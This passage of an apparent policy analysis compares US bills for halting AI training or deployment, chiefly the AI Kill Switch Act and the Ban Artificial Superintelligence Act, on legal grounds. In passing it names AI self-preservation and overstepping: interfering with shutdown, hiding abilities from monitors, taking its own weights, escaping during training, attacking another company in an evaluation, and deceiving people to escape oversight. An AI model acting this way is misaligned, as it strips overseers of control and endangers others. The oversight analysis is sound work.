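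Letting a halted training run resume whenever the regulator missed a deadline would prevent the kind of delay Ensco faced when the government didn't act on its drilling permits. But it would also let training resume on the models that an overworked agency had had the least time to study. Under the FDA's rules, a new clinical trial can start if the agency doesn't respond, but a trial on hold can't resume until the agency allows it. For training runs, Congress could instead give the developer a quick hearing whenever the regulator missed a deadline.

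The Gottheimer bill is also limited because its review comes after the model exists. A November proposal from Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has the same limitation. It would give the government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither measure would stop a model from escaping during training.

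A hold is legally the safest of the three drafts, since the developer has to resolve the doubt. It is also the easiest to abuse. Few developers would sue over a bad hold, for the same reasons that drug companies seldom do. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by writing the grounds for a hold into the statute and making the regulator publish how long each hold lasted.

| Check | Moratorium above 10^25 operations | 60-day individual order | Hold under a licence |
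|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Probably none today | None clear today | The new statute |
| Findings | A weakness common to many developers | Logs of one incident | Gaps or bad results in the developer's file |
| Fit | Poor, unless the training itself is the danger | Good | Good, if the questions concern this run |
| Alternatives | Stop only the stages that use tools | Cut outside connections | Allow a smaller run or the early stages |
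| Duration | 90 days | 60 days | Open-ended, with deadlines for replies |
| Exit condition | Outside test of each developer's containment | Repeat of the exercise that failed | A complete answer to written questions |
| Hearing | Public comments afterwards | Three days after the order | Written exchange, then a hearing on request |
| Review | A trial judge, who can suspend the order | An appeals court, if the statute says so | An appeals court, if the statute says so |
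| Payment | Probably none | Net losses if unlawful, if Congress agrees | Probably none |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, comes closest to authorizing the 60-day order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The sponsor's text, dated July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. At $2 per H100-hour and the H100 rate above, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations. The bill covers a system only if the company also offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

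The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition could cover a shopping assistant that keeps buying the wrong brand, so a court might limit it to dangers like the bill's examples, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

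If DHS issued an order on March 1, the company would have to obey at once. It would have until March 3 to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. If DHS did not answer, the request would count as refused. The company would also have until April 30 to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. DHS would have to report to Congress on its determination, but the bill does not expressly require it to give the company written reasons. Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

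The bill requires DHS to choose action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It lists milder steps, such as suspending particular users, alongside a complete shutdown. The proportionality requirement goes further than *State Farm*, because a court could ask whether the order was proportionate as well as whether DHS had explained it. But the bill sets no limit on how long an order can last and no conditions for lifting it, so a company could comply fully and still not know how to get permission to run its system again.

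A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle would cost about a quarter of that per day. For a developer with more than roughly 417,000 accelerators, the cost of idle hardware alone would exceed the maximum fine, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

#### Unreleased models and training

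OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, but the bill might not cover the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model.

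DHS could reasonably reply that this was no longer red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a "controlled environment", because agents that are attacking another company have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still going on.

The exception makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and developers would run fewer such tests if every failure could lead to a shutdown. Congress could still protect this testing by exempting only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

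DHS could not make this change itself. The bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology by rule, which might let it include unreleased models, but gives it no similar power over the definition of an incident.

It is also unclear whether an order could stop training. The bill says an order "may include" stopping a system from answering, cutting off its users and shutting it down. Other actions are therefore possible, but a developer would argue that the list concerns only finished systems. After *Alabama Realtors*, it would be unwise to leave that question to a court when Congress could add the word "training".

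### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a statutory pause. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23 and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard. The House bill would pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence.

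During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* notes an exception for removing dangerous capabilities or disabling a system. If that is the only exception, a developer might be barred from retraining a released model that was giving harmful medical advice. Congress could avoid this by allowing any change that makes a system safer without making it more capable.

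The bill easily passes the check on power because a statute would impose the pause. Its sponsors also would not have to satisfy *State Farm*. They could answer doubts about the evidence as the German parliament did after Fukushima, by saying that the country no longer accepts the risk. The pause fits the danger they describe, which is that developers will build a system nobody can control.

The exit condition is much weaker. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its component agencies had moved in by March 2003, but those agencies already existed. A department that has to recruit its AI specialists could take much longer. A president could also prolong the pause by hiring slowly or shorten it by rushing out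 weak rules. A year-long pause would cost the developer in the cost example about $1.2 billion at the 30% recovery rate and give it a more serious takings claim than a 90-day pause would.

The definitions are especially important because reckless violations carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and due process requires a criminal law to give fair warning of what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across many kinds of task. When they introduced the bill, the definition applied only to AI that "exceeds" those abilities across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The change leaves fewer existing systems in doubt, but a developer may still not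 know in advance whether a new model will meet the definition.

The bill also restricts "precursor" capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Teknófilo describes the deception capability more narrowly, as deceiving people to escape oversight. The narrower version is much easier to defend, because the broader one would cover the many chatbots that will bluff in a card game.

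A system with such a capability would have to come off the internet, and the developer would have to disable it within 30 days unless someone verified that the capability was gone. The Kill Switch Act instead requires companies to preserve the weights. Preserved weights could be stolen, but they also let a court undo a mistaken order. A developer facing the permanent loss of a model could easily show irreparable harm.

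| Check | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Met for released systems; doubtful for training | Met |
| Findings | Partly met: DHS must determine that an incident occurred | Not required of Congress |
| Fit | Met: action must be proportionate | Met for the sponsors' stated danger, but with a low threshold |
| Alternatives | Met: includes milder steps | Partly met: most existing systems could stay in use |
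| Duration | Not met | Not met |
| Exit condition | Not met | Partly met: staffing and rules, with no date |
| Hearing | Met, after the order | Not required for a general pause; appeals against forfeiture |
| Review | Met: federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Constitutional challenges to the pause |
| Payment | None provided | No compensation among the announced terms |

### Where the bills stand

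None of the three bills appears to have left committee by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 went to the House Homeland Security Committee, H.R. 10538 to House Oversight and Government Reform, and S. 5493 to Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3 will lapse, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the pause was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause on the party's agenda from the first day. However, most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump also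 opposes controls of this kind, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Some in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The Kill Switch Act has a Republican co-sponsor and a narrower aim. Lieu wants it passed before January. If it is not, he will help set the House's agenda afterwards as caucus chair, a post House Democrats elected him to on November 18.
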